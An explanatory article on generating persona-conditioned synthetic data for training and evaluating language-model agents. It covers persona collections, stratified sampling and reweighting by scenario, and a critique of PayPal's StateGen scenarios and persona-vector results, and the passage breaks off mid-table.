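# Persona-conditioned synthetic data for training and testing language-model agents: generating by scenario and by score, and what goes wrong

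## What is persona-conditioned data, and where do the personas come from?

Persona-conditioned synthetic data is text that a language model writes from a description of a person. A developer gives the model a persona, such as a retired bus driver who has just started banking online, usually adds a situation, and collects the message or conversation that such a person might produce. Developers then use these texts to train or test AI systems. Product designers have long worked with a handful of imaginary users, but creating personas in bulk to generate data became popular after *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) described a collection of a billion.

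Developers mostly generate persona-conditioned data because they have no suitable real data. A new product has no users yet. An established one has logs, but *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026), which presents a data-generation platform called StateGen, points out that conversations from live systems contain personal details and payment credentials and need heavy redaction before a model can train on them.

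### The parts of a pipeline

In this field, an agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools or talking with a user. A bank's support agent, for example, reads a customer's message, looks up the account, may ask a question, and then either resolves the issue or passes it to a member of staff. To pass on the right messages, it must rate how urgently each one needs a human, from 1 to 5.

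A persona is a description of a real or invented person that a developer places in a prompt, the text a model receives as input. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) sorts the contents of personas into demographic, psychographic and behavioural attributes, which roughly cover who the person is, how they think and what they do. Some personas are one sentence long, while a StateGen persona is a list of 23 values, including six demographic categories and twelve numerical behavioural traits. A persona collection is a stored set of personas that a pipeline samples from.

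The generator is the language model that writes the synthetic samples. When a sample is a whole conversation rather than a single message, a language model called the simulated user plays the customer turn by turn, with the persona in its prompt. A judge is a language model that rates or compares outputs. Developers adjust a model's parameters on a training set and measure the finished model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A synthetic message could go into either, but it should not go into both for the same agent, because a good score might then show only that the agent was trained on the answer.

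These roles don't have to go to separate models, but Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) tried to keep them apart in *ProactBench*, which tests whether assistants notice needs that a user implies without stating. They took 50 personas from an NVIDIA collection. A planning model received the persona and a scenario and decided what the user would reveal at each turn, and a simulated user put that plan into natural messages. The assistant under test received only the conversation. The judge received the conversation and the scoring rubric, but not the persona. GPT-5.4 still served as both planner and judge, so Harfi and colleagues repeated the scoring with a judge from another model family to check whether this affected the results.

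### One sample, written out

In symbols, the generator $G$ produces a sample $x$ like this:

$$x \sim G(x \mid p, s, y)$$

The sample is a random draw from the texts that $G$ would write given a persona $p$, a scenario $s$ and a target score $y$. It is random because language models sample their words, so the same prompt gives a somewhat different message on a second run. The scenario is the situation, which the developer describes separately from the person. The target score is the rating that the developer wants the sample to deserve. For the bank, one prompt might read:

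> Write a message to a bank's support desk.
> Customer: a retired bus driver, 68, who began using online banking this year.
> Situation: he disputes a card charge.
> Urgency: 4, on a scale from 1 (no human needed) to 5 (a human must step in at once). A 4 means a staff member should read the message today.
> Write only the message. Do not mention the scale or the rating.

And the generator might return (this message is invented):

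> Hello, I was looking at my account on the tablet and there's £240 gone to a shop I've never heard of, it says Tuesday. I was at my sister's Tuesday and had the card on me. I pressed the dispute button but it wants a code and no code comes. The gas and electric goes out tomorrow morning and there won't be enough in there now. Is there somebody I can talk to? I'm in till six. Derek

The bill due tomorrow and the missing code make this a 4. If Derek had watched new charges arriving as he typed, a 5 would be easier to defend. The developer stores the message with the label 4. In training, the agent receives the message alone and learns to answer 4, and in a benchmark, the developer checks whether it does. At this point the 4 is only the score the generator was told to write for, and nobody has yet read the message and agreed that it fits.

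If the developer leaves out $y$, the generator writes a disputed-charge message that a person or a judge has to score afterwards, and the developer doesn't control the mix of scores. If one message in fifty deserved a 5, a batch of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them, and the developer would learn this only after paying for the scoring.

Leaving out $s$ has a similar effect on situations. The model then has to infer what the customer wants from the persona alone, and if the persona is "new to online banking", it may well write about forgotten passwords again and again. With $s$ in the prompt, the developer can set the mix in advance, such as 200 examples about disputed charges and 200 about lost cards.

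In both cases, the finished dataset follows the distribution $q(p,s,y)\,G(x \mid p,s,y)$, where $q$ is the mix of personas $p$, scenarios $s$ and scores $y$, and $G$ is the generator's distribution over texts $x$. The developer sets $q$ for every variable that appears in the prompt, and the generator's tendencies determine the rest.

"Scenario-aware" and "score-aware" generation are descriptive labels for putting $s$ or $y$ into the prompt and fixing the numbers beforehand. They are not established method names, so searching for them will miss most of the literature. Score-aware generation is often called "label-conditioned" generation. Ge and colleagues use the term "persona-driven data synthesis", and the StateGen paper uses "persona-conditioned user simulation", for pipelines that overlap a good deal.

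The persona $p$ can come from real user data, synthetic data or a mixture of the two. *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI* (2025) reviewed 81 articles from a field that includes product design, and found that 41 used real user data, 26 used synthetic data and 14 used a mixture. The best-known early set, PersonaChat (2018), contains short profiles that people wrote by hand. The collections that matter now are thousands of times larger, and their makers built them in quite different ways.

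### Persona Hub: people guessed from web text

A model given the same request a thousand times produces similar answers, so a large and varied dataset needs many different prompts. Earlier methods varied the prompt with existing examples or lists of topics, but the supply of both is limited. Ge and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab built Persona Hub to vary the prompt by persona instead.

They began with a method called text-to-persona. They showed a language model a piece of text from RedPajama v2, a public collection of web pages, and asked who was likely to read, write, like or dislike it. A clinical guideline on injections for children yielded a pediatric nurse who gives injections and looks after the children's comfort. A passage about the mathematics of neural networks yielded a machine-learning researcher. More detailed texts yielded more specific personas.

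This method rarely produces personas for people who leave few traces on the web, such as the children, beggars and behind-the-scenes film crew that Ge and colleagues mention. To reach them, Ge and colleagues added persona-to-persona, in which the model reads a persona and names people in a close relationship to it. The nurse persona, for example, leads to a chronically ill child, a colleague and a medical supplies sales representative. They ran six rounds for each starting persona, citing the theory that six steps of acquaintance connect any two people.

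This produced billions of descriptions, including many near-copies, which Ge and colleagues thinned out in two passes. The first used MinHash, a fast way of estimating how far two texts overlap, to find descriptions with almost the same words. Overlap here is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts together, and they removed duplicates at a threshold of 0.9. That is lenient for one-sentence descriptions. Two personas of ten distinct words each that differ in a single word share 9 words out of 11, or 0.82, so both are kept. The second pass compared meanings, using an embedding model to turn each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They dropped descriptions whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. After they cleaned up the remaining poor entries, 1,015,863,523 personas were left.

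Tencent AI Lab's *Persona Hub* (2024), the project's code and data page, at first offered 200,000 of the billion personas, about one in 5,000. In February 2025 the team added 370 million "expert" personas with unusual skills. Even if all of those belong to the original billion, only a little over a third of it is public. The public part also leans heavily towards experts, so it is a poor match for the customers who contact a bank's support desk, for example.

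Counts of this kind are also a poor measure of how many different people a collection describes. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (Žatuchin and Dzemesjuk, 2026) pooled about 40 million descriptions from four public collections, including Persona Hub and its expert set. Filtering by word overlap at 0.9 left roughly 4.2 million, and filtering by meaning, also at 0.9, left about one million. Because the four sources were pooled before filtering, the figures do not show how much of the repetition came from Persona Hub.

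The method produces personas covering a wide variety of subjects, since almost any topic on the web suggests somebody who cares about it. It does not produce them in realistic proportions, because no step counts how many such people exist. Ge and colleagues note that a billion is about 13% of the world's population, but this compares only the totals, and the personas do not cover 13% of humanity. Nobody checked whether the real readers of a text resemble the person the model guessed. Some entries are not obviously people. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024), which used the collection to vary how models label toxic comments, calls an entry a brief description of an "ideally" human individual, and the team had to clean the set before use.

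### Nemotron-Personas: statistics first, prose afterwards

NVIDIA's collection tries to supply the missing proportions. Meyer and Corneil, in *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, describe a pipeline with four stages.

It opens with personality. For each record the pipeline draws five scores, one for each of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), from a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. Each score becomes one of five labels from "very low" to "very high", and each label brings a stock sentence of description, because a language model responds better to "exceptionally organized" than to "72". On that curve about 38% of people come out average on any one trait and roughly 7% very high. (The sample record that Meyer and Corneil print does not quite follow their own table: an openness score of 67 should read "very high" and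 appears as "high".)

The demographics are then drawn from a probabilistic graphical model, a statistical model that represents which attributes depend on which others. It samples the attributes jointly, so that age, schooling, job, marital status and place of residence fit one another. Sampling each attribute separately would match every national total, but it would also produce people like Meyer and Corneil's example of a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years. The model's numbers come from census tables, administrative records and public surveys.

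A language model starts writing only after the demographic and personality data are in place. The first call turns the data into a cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies. A second call turns all of that into a general description of the person and short descriptions of them in different parts of life, such as work, money, health and travel.

This last stage explains the collection's sizes, because each invented person counts as six personas, one per description. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* (2025), the first release, had 600,000 personas in 100,000 records, and *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) has 6 million, in a million records according to the dataset's listing. Meyer and Corneil put the whole collection, with editions for Japan, India, Brazil and other countries, at about 53 million personas. NVIDIA uses them to train its own Nemotron models, for instance by giving a persona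 to a simulated user who then asks an agent for help with a set of tools.

The census figures guarantee something real, within limits that the data sheets state. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025) covers adults only and assumes that occupation does not depend on zip code once one knows education, age and sex:

$$P(\text{job} \mid \text{zip}, \text{education}, \text{age}, \text{sex}) = P(\text{job} \mid \text{education}, \text{age}, \text{sex})$$

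If occupation is independent of location given age, sex and education, a 45-year-old man without a degree is as likely to fish for a living in Kansas as in an Alaskan port. For the extended Japanese edition, NVIDIA makes the less plausible assumption that occupation is independent of education given prefecture and sex. Among sampled men in the same prefecture, surgeons would then have no more schooling on average than lorry drivers.

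These assumptions come from gaps in the data. National statistics tend to appear as separate tables, and *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* argues that nobody can rebuild whole, realistic people from them. *PERSONA* (2024), an earlier project that modelled its personas on the US population, faced the same problem because standard census data contain few breakdowns by several attributes at once and nothing about character. Its makers sampled personality scores and had GPT-4 write the rest.

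Users of Nemotron-Personas can rely on the distribution of ages and jobs, but much less on the prose descriptions, because census tables don't record attitudes, such as how a retired driver in Ohio feels about his bank. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which draws 1,000 adults from the American edition to train an assistant, sensibly uses the attributes as background for the simulation and does not treat them as the person's true preferences.

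Developers still infer some personas from text. The pipeline behind *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), an agent model that runs on the user's own device, mostly works like NVIDIA's: it samples demographics and Big Five scores, and a model expands them into a full profile. For some profiles, the developers also show the model a random piece of text and ask for a persona who could have written it, because random sampling alone gave too little variety.

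### Personas drawn from real people

Another option is to start with a real person's words. In *Synthia*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) used public posts from Bluesky, a social network. They kept users with between 100 and 1,000 posts over two years, because the model tended to make things up when it had fewer posts and more would not fit into its input. That left about 650,000 users. They removed names, links and contact details, sampled about 3,000 users, and had Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, write a first-person life story from each user's posts.

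Real material seems to make the stories more consistent. A judge model, which Rahimzadeh and colleagues had checked against human annotators, found contradictions in 18% of these personas and in 63% of those from Anthology, an earlier collection of life stories that a model wrote without basing them on real people. One Anthology narrator recalls *The Lion King* and *Mary Poppins* as films from around the same time, though they were released thirty years apart. The hand-written PersonaChat profiles had the lowest rate, at 4%, but they are also very short, which leaves less room for contradictions. A model can still invent details when it works from real posts. One of the Bluesky personas comes from a wealthy family but, a few lines later, wants to help his immigrant parents with their living expenses.

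Surveys give fewer but more reliable facts, since a real person at least gave each answer. The risk is testing a persona on the same answers used to build it. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) compares personas built from survey answers with personas built from other records of behaviour. When the persona and the test come from the same survey, the paper avoids this overlap by using some questions to build the persona and others to test it.

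"Grounded" can also have a weaker meaning, where real text supplies the attributes in a persona but not their values. *DeepPersona* (2025) takes its tree of human attributes from real-world discourse, and a model then fills in the values to make a long profile.

The source of the personas determines who can be represented. For example, Bluesky personas describe people who post there in English at least about once a week, which probably excludes a man who got his first tablet this year.

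### MatrAIx: 8.3 billion records

The largest collection combines sampled people with real ones. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, describe every person by up to 1,290 attributes, each with a fixed list of possible values, from age bracket and risk tolerance to an interest in knitting. The synthetic records come from a dependency graph. Each attribute is a node, an arrow runs from one attribute to another that depends on it, and the program fills in the attributes in an order that reaches causes before effects. For each possible value $v$ of an attribute it computes

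$$P(v \mid \text{parents}) \propto \pi(v)\, r(v)\, m(v)$$

Here $\pi(v)$ is the value's share in the whole population. The factor $r(v)$ raises or lowers that share in the light of what the record already contains, and $m(v)$ is 0 for combinations that a rule forbids and 1 otherwise. Li and colleagues work through English proficiency for someone in North America whose primary language is English, with made-up numbers:

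| Proficiency | Whole population, π | Given language | Given region | m | Weight | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Basic | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.053 | 2.8% |
| Fluent | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.420 | 22.4% |
| Native | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1 | 1.400 | 74.7% |

"Native" has a starting share of 0.15. The language multiplies this by 0.60/0.15 = 4 and the region by 0.35/0.15 ≈ 2.33, giving a weight of 0.15 × 4 × 2.33 = 1.4. Dividing by the sum of all weights, 1.873, gives 74.7%. Rare personas remain possible, since "basic" still has a 2.8% share, while the mask removes impossible ones.

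Multiplying the factors is exact only if language and region are unrelated among people of equal proficiency, which is doubtful here. Where they are related, the same evidence counts twice. Li and colleagues chose to multiply because no available dataset reports all the attributes jointly, and they include an exponent that can weaken a factor. The graph is also sparse. Its 1,290 attributes form more than 830,000 pairs, but it has only 6,999 arrows, so the great majority of pairs can be connected only through other attributes.

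The human records come from six sources. A language model extracted attributes from Wikipedia biographies, Amazon review histories and self-descriptions in PRISM, a study of people's preferences about AI. Answers from a developer survey and the General Social Survey map directly to attributes, and 355 volunteers filled in a questionnaire. An attribute stays empty if the source gives no evidence for it, which happens often; the General Social Survey, for example, supplies only 18 variables. Li and colleagues warn that "human-grounded" describes a record's origin and is "not a guarantee that every extracted field is a verified fact". Six people rated 100 of the extracted personas against the source material, giving an average score of 4.135 out of 5.

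The team chose the dataset's final size, 8.4 billion records, to resemble the world's population. A sampler of this kind can produce as many records as storage allows. The team began with 10,002,288,277 records. Twenty-one contradiction rules removed 239,310 of them, and deduplication removed about 253 million more. The largest cut removed 1.35 billion synthetic records solely to reach the chosen size. Of the records that remain, 2.2 million have a human source.

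The public release is much smaller, with 999,847 records, of which 599,847 are human-grounded. More than half of the human-grounded records describe people with Wikipedia biographies. To offset such imbalances, Li and colleagues chose the 400,000 synthetic records to bring the whole release close to published world figures on age, region, gender identity and urban or rural residence. They call this a best-effort match on those four attributes and don't claim a match on the other 1,286 or on combinations. A bank would also want to match its own customers, especially those who write to support, and no public collection contains that distribution.

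## Why is generation divided by scenario, and how is it done?

A language model allowed to choose its own situations keeps choosing the same few. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured this tendency in very small choices by giving 105 models 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named, and for 28 of the 96 requests, a single answer made up at least 80% of replies. Using several models adds only limited variety, because models that avoid the most common answer tend to agree on the second most common. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. In 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had records of people's answers, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

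These percentages don't apply to support messages, which can vary much more than a single word. But people who generate longer texts see the same tendency, which *CircuitSynth* (2026) calls "coverage collapse". A developer also can't assume that the model's favourite situations are common in real life. In Parikh's data, only 14 of the 96 requests had a favourite that was more common in ordinary text than every other answer given.

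The situations that go missing may be the ones where mistakes are expensive. Suppose, in an invented example, that 80% of the bank's messages are everyday account questions, 15% are disputed charges, and 5% come from customers whom a fraudster is talking into moving their savings, and that the agent handles 90%, 70% and 40% of these correctly. The scam messages are then 5% of the traffic but 19% of the failures, and each failure may cost a customer thousands of pounds. A test set with only three or four scam messages gives almost no information about how the agent handles them.

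### Oversample, then reweight

The remedy comes from survey statistics. The developer divides the data into strata, here the scenarios, decides how many samples each one gets, and measures the success rate in each. The overall success rate is then a weighted sum:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_s w_s\, \hat p_s$$

Here $w_s$ is scenario $s$'s share of real traffic, and $\hat p_s$ is the agent's measured success rate in that scenario. For the bank, this gives 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.845. A plain average of the three rates gives 0.667, which would be right only if each scenario made up a third of the bank's traffic.

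Because the weights restore the real mix afterwards, the developer is free to choose the sample sizes for other reasons. The standard error of a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent samples is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 300 samples in all, three ways of dividing them work out like this:

| Allocation | Everyday | Disputed charge | Scam | Standard error, scam rate | Standard error, overall rate |
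|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to traffic | 240 | 45 | 15 | 0.13 | 0.020 |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Neyman | 216 | 62 | 22 | 0.10 | 0.019 |

Proportional sampling gives 15 scam messages, so the 95% interval for the scam success rate runs from about 0.15 to 0.65. Using 100 messages narrows the interval to about 0.30 to 0.50, but slightly increases the uncertainty in the overall figure, from 0.020 to 0.025. This is worthwhile for most developers, so the usual advice is to oversample the rare scenarios and then reweight.

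The third row is the allocation that makes the overall figure as precise as possible. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives it from a form that many allocation problems share, minimising $\sum_j a_j/n_j$ while the sample sizes $n_j$ add up to a fixed budget. Setting the derivative to zero gives $n_j \propto \sqrt{a_j}$. The variance of the overall rate has $a_j = w_j^2 S_j^2$, where $w_j$ is a stratum's traffic share and $S_j$ is the standard deviation of outcomes within it, so the best sizes are proportional to $w_j S_j$. This is called Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper. If the developer cares equally about every scenario's own rate, the traffic shares drop out, leaving $n_j \propto S_j$. For the bank, that gives 72, 110 and 118 samples, which is close to an equal split.

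Neyman allocation needs the standard deviations in advance, but developers have to estimate them from the same samples they are allocating, as *TS-Neyman* (2026) points out. The gain is modest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compared allocations on a set of exam questions, with strata based on a smaller model's uncertainty. Equal and proportional allocation both had about 91% of the squared error of simple random sampling, and an approximation to Neyman allocation had about 84%. The bank's figures are similar for proportional (88%) and Neyman allocation (85%), but equal allocation raises its squared error to 144% because one scenario holds most of the traffic. Strata therefore add little for a developer who wants only the overall score, but they are useful when somebody needs to know how the agent does in each scenario.

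*LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) reports that fine strata were impractical when people did the labelling, because each stratum needed many search queries, and became practical once a language model did it.

Published benchmarks often have strata with too few questions to measure performance precisely. *ConvoMem Benchmark* (Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong, 2025), which tests whether assistants remember earlier conversations, criticises a predecessor for having only 30 questions about users' preferences, which gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. ConvoMem has 75,336 questions, but they are unevenly distributed. One combination of question type and difficulty has 10,000 questions, while another has only 16 and so a margin of about 25 points.

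Reweighting corrects only the mix of scenarios. The rate $\hat p_s$ still describes synthetic messages, which may be easier or harder than real ones in the same scenario. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) reports how often keyword search needed help from a language model in a live search system: on over 90% of synthetic queries, but only 27.8% of real ones. The real queries averaged seven words and tended to reuse the wording of the target article, while the synthetic ones had 10–20 words and a richer vocabulary. Weighting the synthetic queries by topic would not have closed that gap, because the difference was in phrasing.

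### From a list of scenarios to a dataset

The first step is to list the scenarios. A bank with logs can count what customers write about, which gives it both the list and the weights. A developer without logs usually asks experts or a language model. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write lists as trees, with broad categories that branch into narrower ones. The model proposed several sets of entries for each branch, and a separate call then merged, removed and added entries. The resulting trees contained 74–78% of the categories in six trees made by experts, compared with about half when the model wrote each tree in a single pass. About a quarter of the experts' categories were still missing, and a developer without an expert list can't tell which ones.

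*TreeSynth* (2025) also splits the space of possible samples into a tree and generates samples separately at the end of each branch, which raised diversity by up to 45.2% over the datasets and methods it was compared with. *CircuitSynth* argues that trees handle overlapping categories poorly. A disputed charge on a stolen card belongs under both "disputed charge" and "lost or stolen card", and if both branches produce it, its share of the data no longer matches the plan.

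Pakhomov and colleagues use a simpler method. They ask the model for 50 to 100 scenarios for a persona in a single call, so that its earlier scenarios are in context and it can avoid repeating them. They then turn the scenarios into questions, one at a time.

The developer next has to match scenarios with personas, and there are two common designs. One derives the scenarios from the personas. For ProactBench, the test of unstated needs, Harfi and colleagues generated 500 candidate scenarios from their 50 personas. They kept 25, from 19 personas, with five in each of five areas of life such as work, food and travel. They then wrote a plan for each scenario in each of ten communication styles, making 250 plans.

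The other design fixes the scenarios and puts every persona through all of them. *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell how a particular character would act, given that character's memories. The researchers wrote 64 scenarios, eight for each of eight life stages, without any particular character in mind. They crossed these with 11 invented characters to make 704 pairs, and experts removed 31 as unsuitable. Crossing makes personas much easier to compare, because when they all face the same situations, a difference between two characters can't come from one having faced harder situations. Scenarios derived from personas fit the person better, but they don't rule out this explanation.

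Generation is mostly a matter of dividing the sample budget among combinations of attributes. Davidson and colleagues give the example of 200 combinations, where a budget of 100 samples can cover at most half of them and a budget of 800 allows four samples for each. Repeating a request with the same attributes makes the outputs more alike, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. To address this, they have the model write several prompts for a combination at once and keep only some of them.

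A coverage check then compares the finished samples with the plan. Davidson and colleagues give a model the whole tree, have it assign each sample to the closest entry, and count how many entries have at least one sample. This catches messages that drifted from their instructions, such as a "scam" message that is really about a forgotten password, but it can't detect scenarios missing from the tree. By this measure, their synthetic datasets nearly always covered more of a subject than the real ones did, though a model had written the tree used to measure both.

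Finally, the developer discards bad samples, which can undo the balance that the earlier steps created. Harfi and colleagues had a judge audit their 250 plans, and 198 dialogues remained at the end. The five areas of life were equal at the start but finished with between 33 dialogues (travel) and 46 (work). Travel plans failed more often because they tended to need live information that the assistant didn't have. The communication styles ended with between 3 and 13 dialogues each.

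Automatic filters also tend to reject difficult samples. When Davidson and colleagues had a model check answers to mathematics problems, the rejected problems were harder on average, even among those that people had rated as equally complex. The filter removed 61% of their generated law exam questions, probably because the generator was weak at law. Pakhomov and colleagues keep a question only if small models answer it correctly several times when given the relevant conversations, which leaves fewer than 5% of their examples. They do this to test memory rather than comprehension, but it also removes every ambiguous question.

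*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious version of this problem. If an organisation with incomplete data, such as a single bank, keeps only the synthetic samples that resemble its own records, it removes cases that are rare in those records but matter elsewhere. When models train repeatedly on the remaining samples, the data loses diversity faster. A sensible precaution is to record the rejection rate for each scenario and generate more samples for those that lost the most. This restores the counts, but not the harder cases within a scenario if the filter keeps rejecting them.

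### StateGen's scenarios

For an agent that uses tools, a scenario has to describe the bank's computer systems as well as the customer's problem. PayPal's StateGen platform uses a structured file for this. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* describes the file's four parts: what the customer knows, what the company's records contain, what the customer wants, and what should have changed by the end. Derek knows about the £240 charge, and the records list the transaction and the shop. He wants the money back before his bill goes out, and at the end there should be an open dispute.

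Language models write such files quickly but make mistakes. For example, a scenario may have a customer dispute a charge that is not in the records, and an agent trained on the resulting conversation would learn to make things up. StateGen therefore uses ordinary code to check each file, including whether a dispute refers to at least one transaction. The code also flags near-duplicates with a similarity score, $2M/(|x|+|y|)$, where $M$ is the number of characters that match in order and $|x|$ and $|y|$ are the texts' lengths. "I need to dispute a charge" and "I want to dispute a charge" have 26 characters each and share 23, so they score 0.88, above the 0.85 threshold for scenario descriptions. Language models then answer six questions about the file, including whether the persona is likely to want what the scenario says.

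Once a scenario passes, a simulated user talks to the agent for up to ten turns, and another model simulates the tools the agent calls. A separate model, the state manager, updates the records. A fact can enter the records only if the scenario file contained it or a tool with permission to write created it. At the end, a judge scores the conversation on eight criteria, such as whether the agent achieved the customer's goal.

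PayPal generated 64,698 conversations this way, in three sets. All the conversations are synthetic, although the paper calls the sets "production corpora". The largest set has 49,331 conversations from 312 scenarios. The other two cover a customer-relations assistant, with 12,224 conversations from 77 scenarios for training and 3,143 from 20 other scenarios for testing.

These totals make the data look more informative than it is, since each scenario accounts for nearly 160 conversations on average, and conversations that share a scenario tend to succeed or fail together. With $m$ conversations per scenario and a correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes, $n$ conversations are worth about

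$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.05 would reduce 49,331 conversations to about 5,600, and the 3,143 in the test set to about 360. Peng and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole scenarios when they calculate confidence intervals. The StateGen paper reports no intervals.

The StateGen paper reports an average overall score of 6.25 out of 10 on the training scenarios and 5.44 on the test scenarios. It takes the drop as a sign that the data doesn't reward memorisation. A simpler explanation is that the 20 test scenarios happen to be harder than the 77 training scenarios, and a caption in the paper describes them that way.

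### PayPal's persona vector

*A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) is a separate paper on the personas in StateGen. Unusually, it gives nearly every probability and threshold, so readers can follow a persona from the random draw to the finished prompt.

Six of the 23 values are demographic: country or region, age bracket, contact channel, device, command of English and available time. The program draws each one independently from a fixed table. By default, 15% of users are in the UK, 5% are 65 or older and 10% use a tablet, so a user like Derek appears with probability 0.15 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00075, or about 37 times in 49,331 conversations. Because the draws are independent, older people are also no more likely than students to telephone. Each value adds a line of guidance to the prompt, so a user in India,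 for instance, pays in rupees and knows the local payment system.

Twelve values describe behaviour, including patience, assertiveness, digital literacy and use of slang. Each runs from 0 to 1. The starting point is one of eight hand-written profiles, such as "tech-savvy", "budget-conscious" or "error-prone", and the program adds random noise to the profile's base value:

$$t_i = \text{clip}(t_i^{\text{base}} + \varepsilon_i,\ 0,\ 1), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad \sigma = 0.08$$

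"Clip" sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. With $\sigma = 0.08$, 95% of draws are within 0.157 of the base value.

The simulated user receives a description of each trait instead of these numbers. The program sorts each trait into "low" (under 0.35), "medium" (0.35 up to 0.70) or "high" (0.70 and over), and each level has a stock description. High assertiveness, for example, becomes "Direct, demanding, knows what they want, may be blunt". Noise in a trait therefore changes the prompt mainly when it pushes the value across a boundary. A base value of 0.65 becomes "high" about 27% of the time. A base value of 0.95, which the tech-savvy profile has for digital literacy, drops to "medium" about once in a thousand draws. Seven rules each add a sentence for certain pairs of traits. For instance, a user with low digital literacy and little trust in the platform is described as double-checking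 every step.

The last five values are emotions: frustration, anxiety, trust, confidence and stress. These depend on the scenario:

$$e_i = \text{clip}(u_i + \delta_{i,s},\ 0,\ 1), \qquad u_i \sim \text{Uniform}(l_i, h_i)$$

The program draws a starting value $u_i$ uniformly from the profile's range, $l_i$ to $h_i$, and adds a fixed shift $\delta_{i,s}$ for the scenario $s$. A dispute adds 0.25 to frustration and 0.20 to anxiety and subtracts 0.20 from trust, while a checkout adds 0.15 to anxiety and 0.10 to stress. If a profile has a low starting frustration, between 0.20 and 0.34, a dispute raises it to a medium level, between 0.45 and 0.59. The emotions then stay fixed for the whole conversation, so a user does not become angrier when the agent fails.

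Each conversation also gets one of four levels of query complexity, set separately from the persona. The opening message can be simple (3–8 words), medium (8–15), complex (15–30) or vague (3–15 words, and no terms like "dispute"). A vague opening might be "something's not right with my account", which forces the agent to ask questions before it can use its tools.

The amount of noise is a compromise. Khedar and colleagues tried four settings and measured how often a trait landed in a different level from the one its profile intended, and how many opening messages were near-copies of another:

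| Noise, σ | Traits that change level | Near-duplicate openings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| 0.08 | 14.7% | 3.1% |
| 0.12 | 24.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.15 | 31.8% | 0.4% |

At the lowest setting, one opening in eight is a near-copy. At the highest, nearly four of the twelve traits change level in a typical persona, and "patient" users start snapping in their first message. The chosen value, 0.08, changes fewer than two traits per persona and leaves 3% of openings as near-copies. The duplicate measure compares only wording, so it misses cases where two customers describe the same problem in different words.

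Khedar and colleagues multiply all the options together to get about 5.95 trillion distinct prompts. They acknowledge that the profiles reduce the number within reach. The reduction is drastic because the medium band is more than four standard deviations wide, so a trait that starts low almost never ends up high. Most of the combinations are too far from all eight profiles to appear in practice, so the system mainly produces variations on those eight.

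### What the results support

In the largest set, the agent achieved the customer's goal in 67.0% of conversations with the "tier-1" profile, a knowledgeable and cooperative user, and in 51.2% with the budget-conscious profile. Khedar and colleagues present this 15.8-point spread as proof that personas change how well the agent does. Sampling error is unlikely to explain all of it, because each profile has at least 400 conversations, which gives each success rate a standard error of at most about 2.5 points before allowing for shared scenarios.

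A difference in scenarios is harder to rule out. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of easy scenarios and 40% of hard ones, regardless of the persona. A profile with 80% easy scenarios would then score 80%, and a profile with 20% easy scenarios would score 50%. Khedar and colleagues don't report how scenarios were spread across profiles, but they write that "Curious scenarios are harder than vanilla booking". "Curious" is the name of a profile, which suggests that at least one profile had its own scenarios. Running every profile on the same scenarios, as Peng and colleagues do, would settle the question, as would weighting every profile's results to the same mix of scenarios.

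The test of the emotional shifts has a similar flaw. Khedar and colleagues compared the "power user" profile in disputes and checkouts. In disputes, the user pushed back 23% more often and conversations were 1.4 turns longer, which they attribute to the added frustration and reduced trust. But customers have more to argue about in a dispute than in a checkout, even without the shifts. To isolate the effect of the shifts, they would need to run the same disputes with the shifts switched off.

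Their claim about query complexity conflicts with their own table. They write that the effects of persona and complexity are "additive", meaning that vagueness costs every persona about the same. These are the success rates they report, with the gap added:

| Query | Tech-savvy | Error-prone | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 72.1% | 61.2% | 10.9 |
| Medium | 68.3% | 56.8% | 11.5 |
| Complex | 61.5% | 48.9% | 12.6 |
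| Vague | 54.8% | 36.5% | 18.3 |

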